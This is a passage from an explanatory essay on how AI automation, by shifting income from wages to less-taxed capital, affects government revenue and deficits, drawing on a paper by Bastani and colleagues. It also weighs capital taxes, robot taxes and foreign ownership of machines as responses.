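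The middle column below follows from the paper's figures. The last column applies the same tax rates to a harsher case, in which wages halve and owners receive the difference.

| Per 100 of initial output | Before | Main scenario | Wages halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 51.9 | 53.4 | 26.0 |
| Capital income | 48.1 | 59.2 | 74.0 |
| Tax on wages | 19.2 | 19.7 | 9.6 |
| Tax on capital income | 9.4 | 11.6 | 14.5 |
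| Total of both taxes | 28.6 | 31.3 | 24.1 |
| Share of the total that comes from wages | 67% | 63% | 40% |

In the main scenario the government collects more than before, but its revenue grows more slowly than the economy. Whether that is a problem depends on spending. Bastani and colleagues calculate the change in the deficit, as a share of output, as

1.196 × change in public services' share of output − 0.174 × change in the labour share

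The 0.174 is the gap between the two tax rates. The 1.196 includes the consumption tax the government loses when free public services replace some of what people buy in shops.

If public services grow as fast as people want, they keep roughly their old share of output, the labour share falls by about 4.5 points, and the deficit rises by 0.87% of output. If the government instead provides the same services as before, the services' share of output falls by about two points and the deficit shrinks by 1.54% of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

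More automation in schools and hospitals does not solve the problem. It makes services cheaper but also shifts income from wages to capital, which is taxed less. When services grow with demand, the second effect is larger in all but two EU countries.

A deficit of 0.87% of output is unpleasant but manageable, and it is unlikely to make a government slow a technology that has raised output by 12%. Governments could also close the deficit by limiting the growth of cash benefits such as pensions, which cost 17.6% of output in the EU. If these benefits rose only in line with prices, their share of output would fall by about two points, which is more than enough. Pensioners would bear the burden, because their incomes would fall behind everyone else's.

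The model probably understates the loss because it leaves out unemployment. It also assumes that companies can rent as many machines as they want at a fixed price. If the number of machines cannot grow, wages fall by 9–10% instead of rising. The deficit then rises by less, 0.47%, because cheaper labour makes public services cheaper.

### Saving jobs or taxing something else

In the harsher case in the table, the government loses 4.5 of the 28.6 it used to collect, or about 16%. That would be a serious shortfall, but the government could recover all of it by raising the tax on capital income from 19.6% to about 26%, without saving any jobs. Losing the revenue gives a government a reason to act, but not necessarily to protect workers.

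If the government went further and taxed wages and capital income at the same rate, it would lose no revenue when automation shifted income from wages to capital. It would then have no financial reason to care whether people worked. Even with the smaller increase to 26%, only a third of these taxes would come from wages, half the original share.

A tax can protect jobs if it reduces what a firm gains by replacing a person. Bastani and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who argue that the American tax system favours machines over people and has led firms to automate too much. Suppose a worker costs 100 and a machine that does the same job costs 80. A 25% tax on the machine, or a cut of 20 in taxes on the worker's pay, would remove the firm's reason to switch. In 2017 South Korea's government took a small step in this direction by moving to reduce a tax break for companies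 that invest in automation.

But if the machine costs 10, the tax would have to be 900%. A tax on profits would not help either, as in the layoff trap. So this brake, like more expensive compute, mainly protects people whose replacement by machines would save little money.

Governments have the strongest financial reason to slow automation when foreigners own the machines. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds and pay tax on it only in their home countries, the deficit rises by 2.9% of output even if public services do not grow. Such a government gains little from each job AI takes over and loses the tax on the wages. It might reasonably limit the use of foreign AI or require firms that use it to keep some staff.

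Again, though, it could tax the machines instead. If foreign owners pay tax where firms use their machines, the deficit rises by only 0.8% when services grow with demand, and by 0.2% when they stay fixed. The owners' home government may object. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies' digital revenue. The tax would have fallen mostly on American firms, and Canada dropped it. A country that cannot collect such a tax has more reason to protect its workers' jobs, but the same foreign pressure could make it hard to restrict the AI that replaces those workers.
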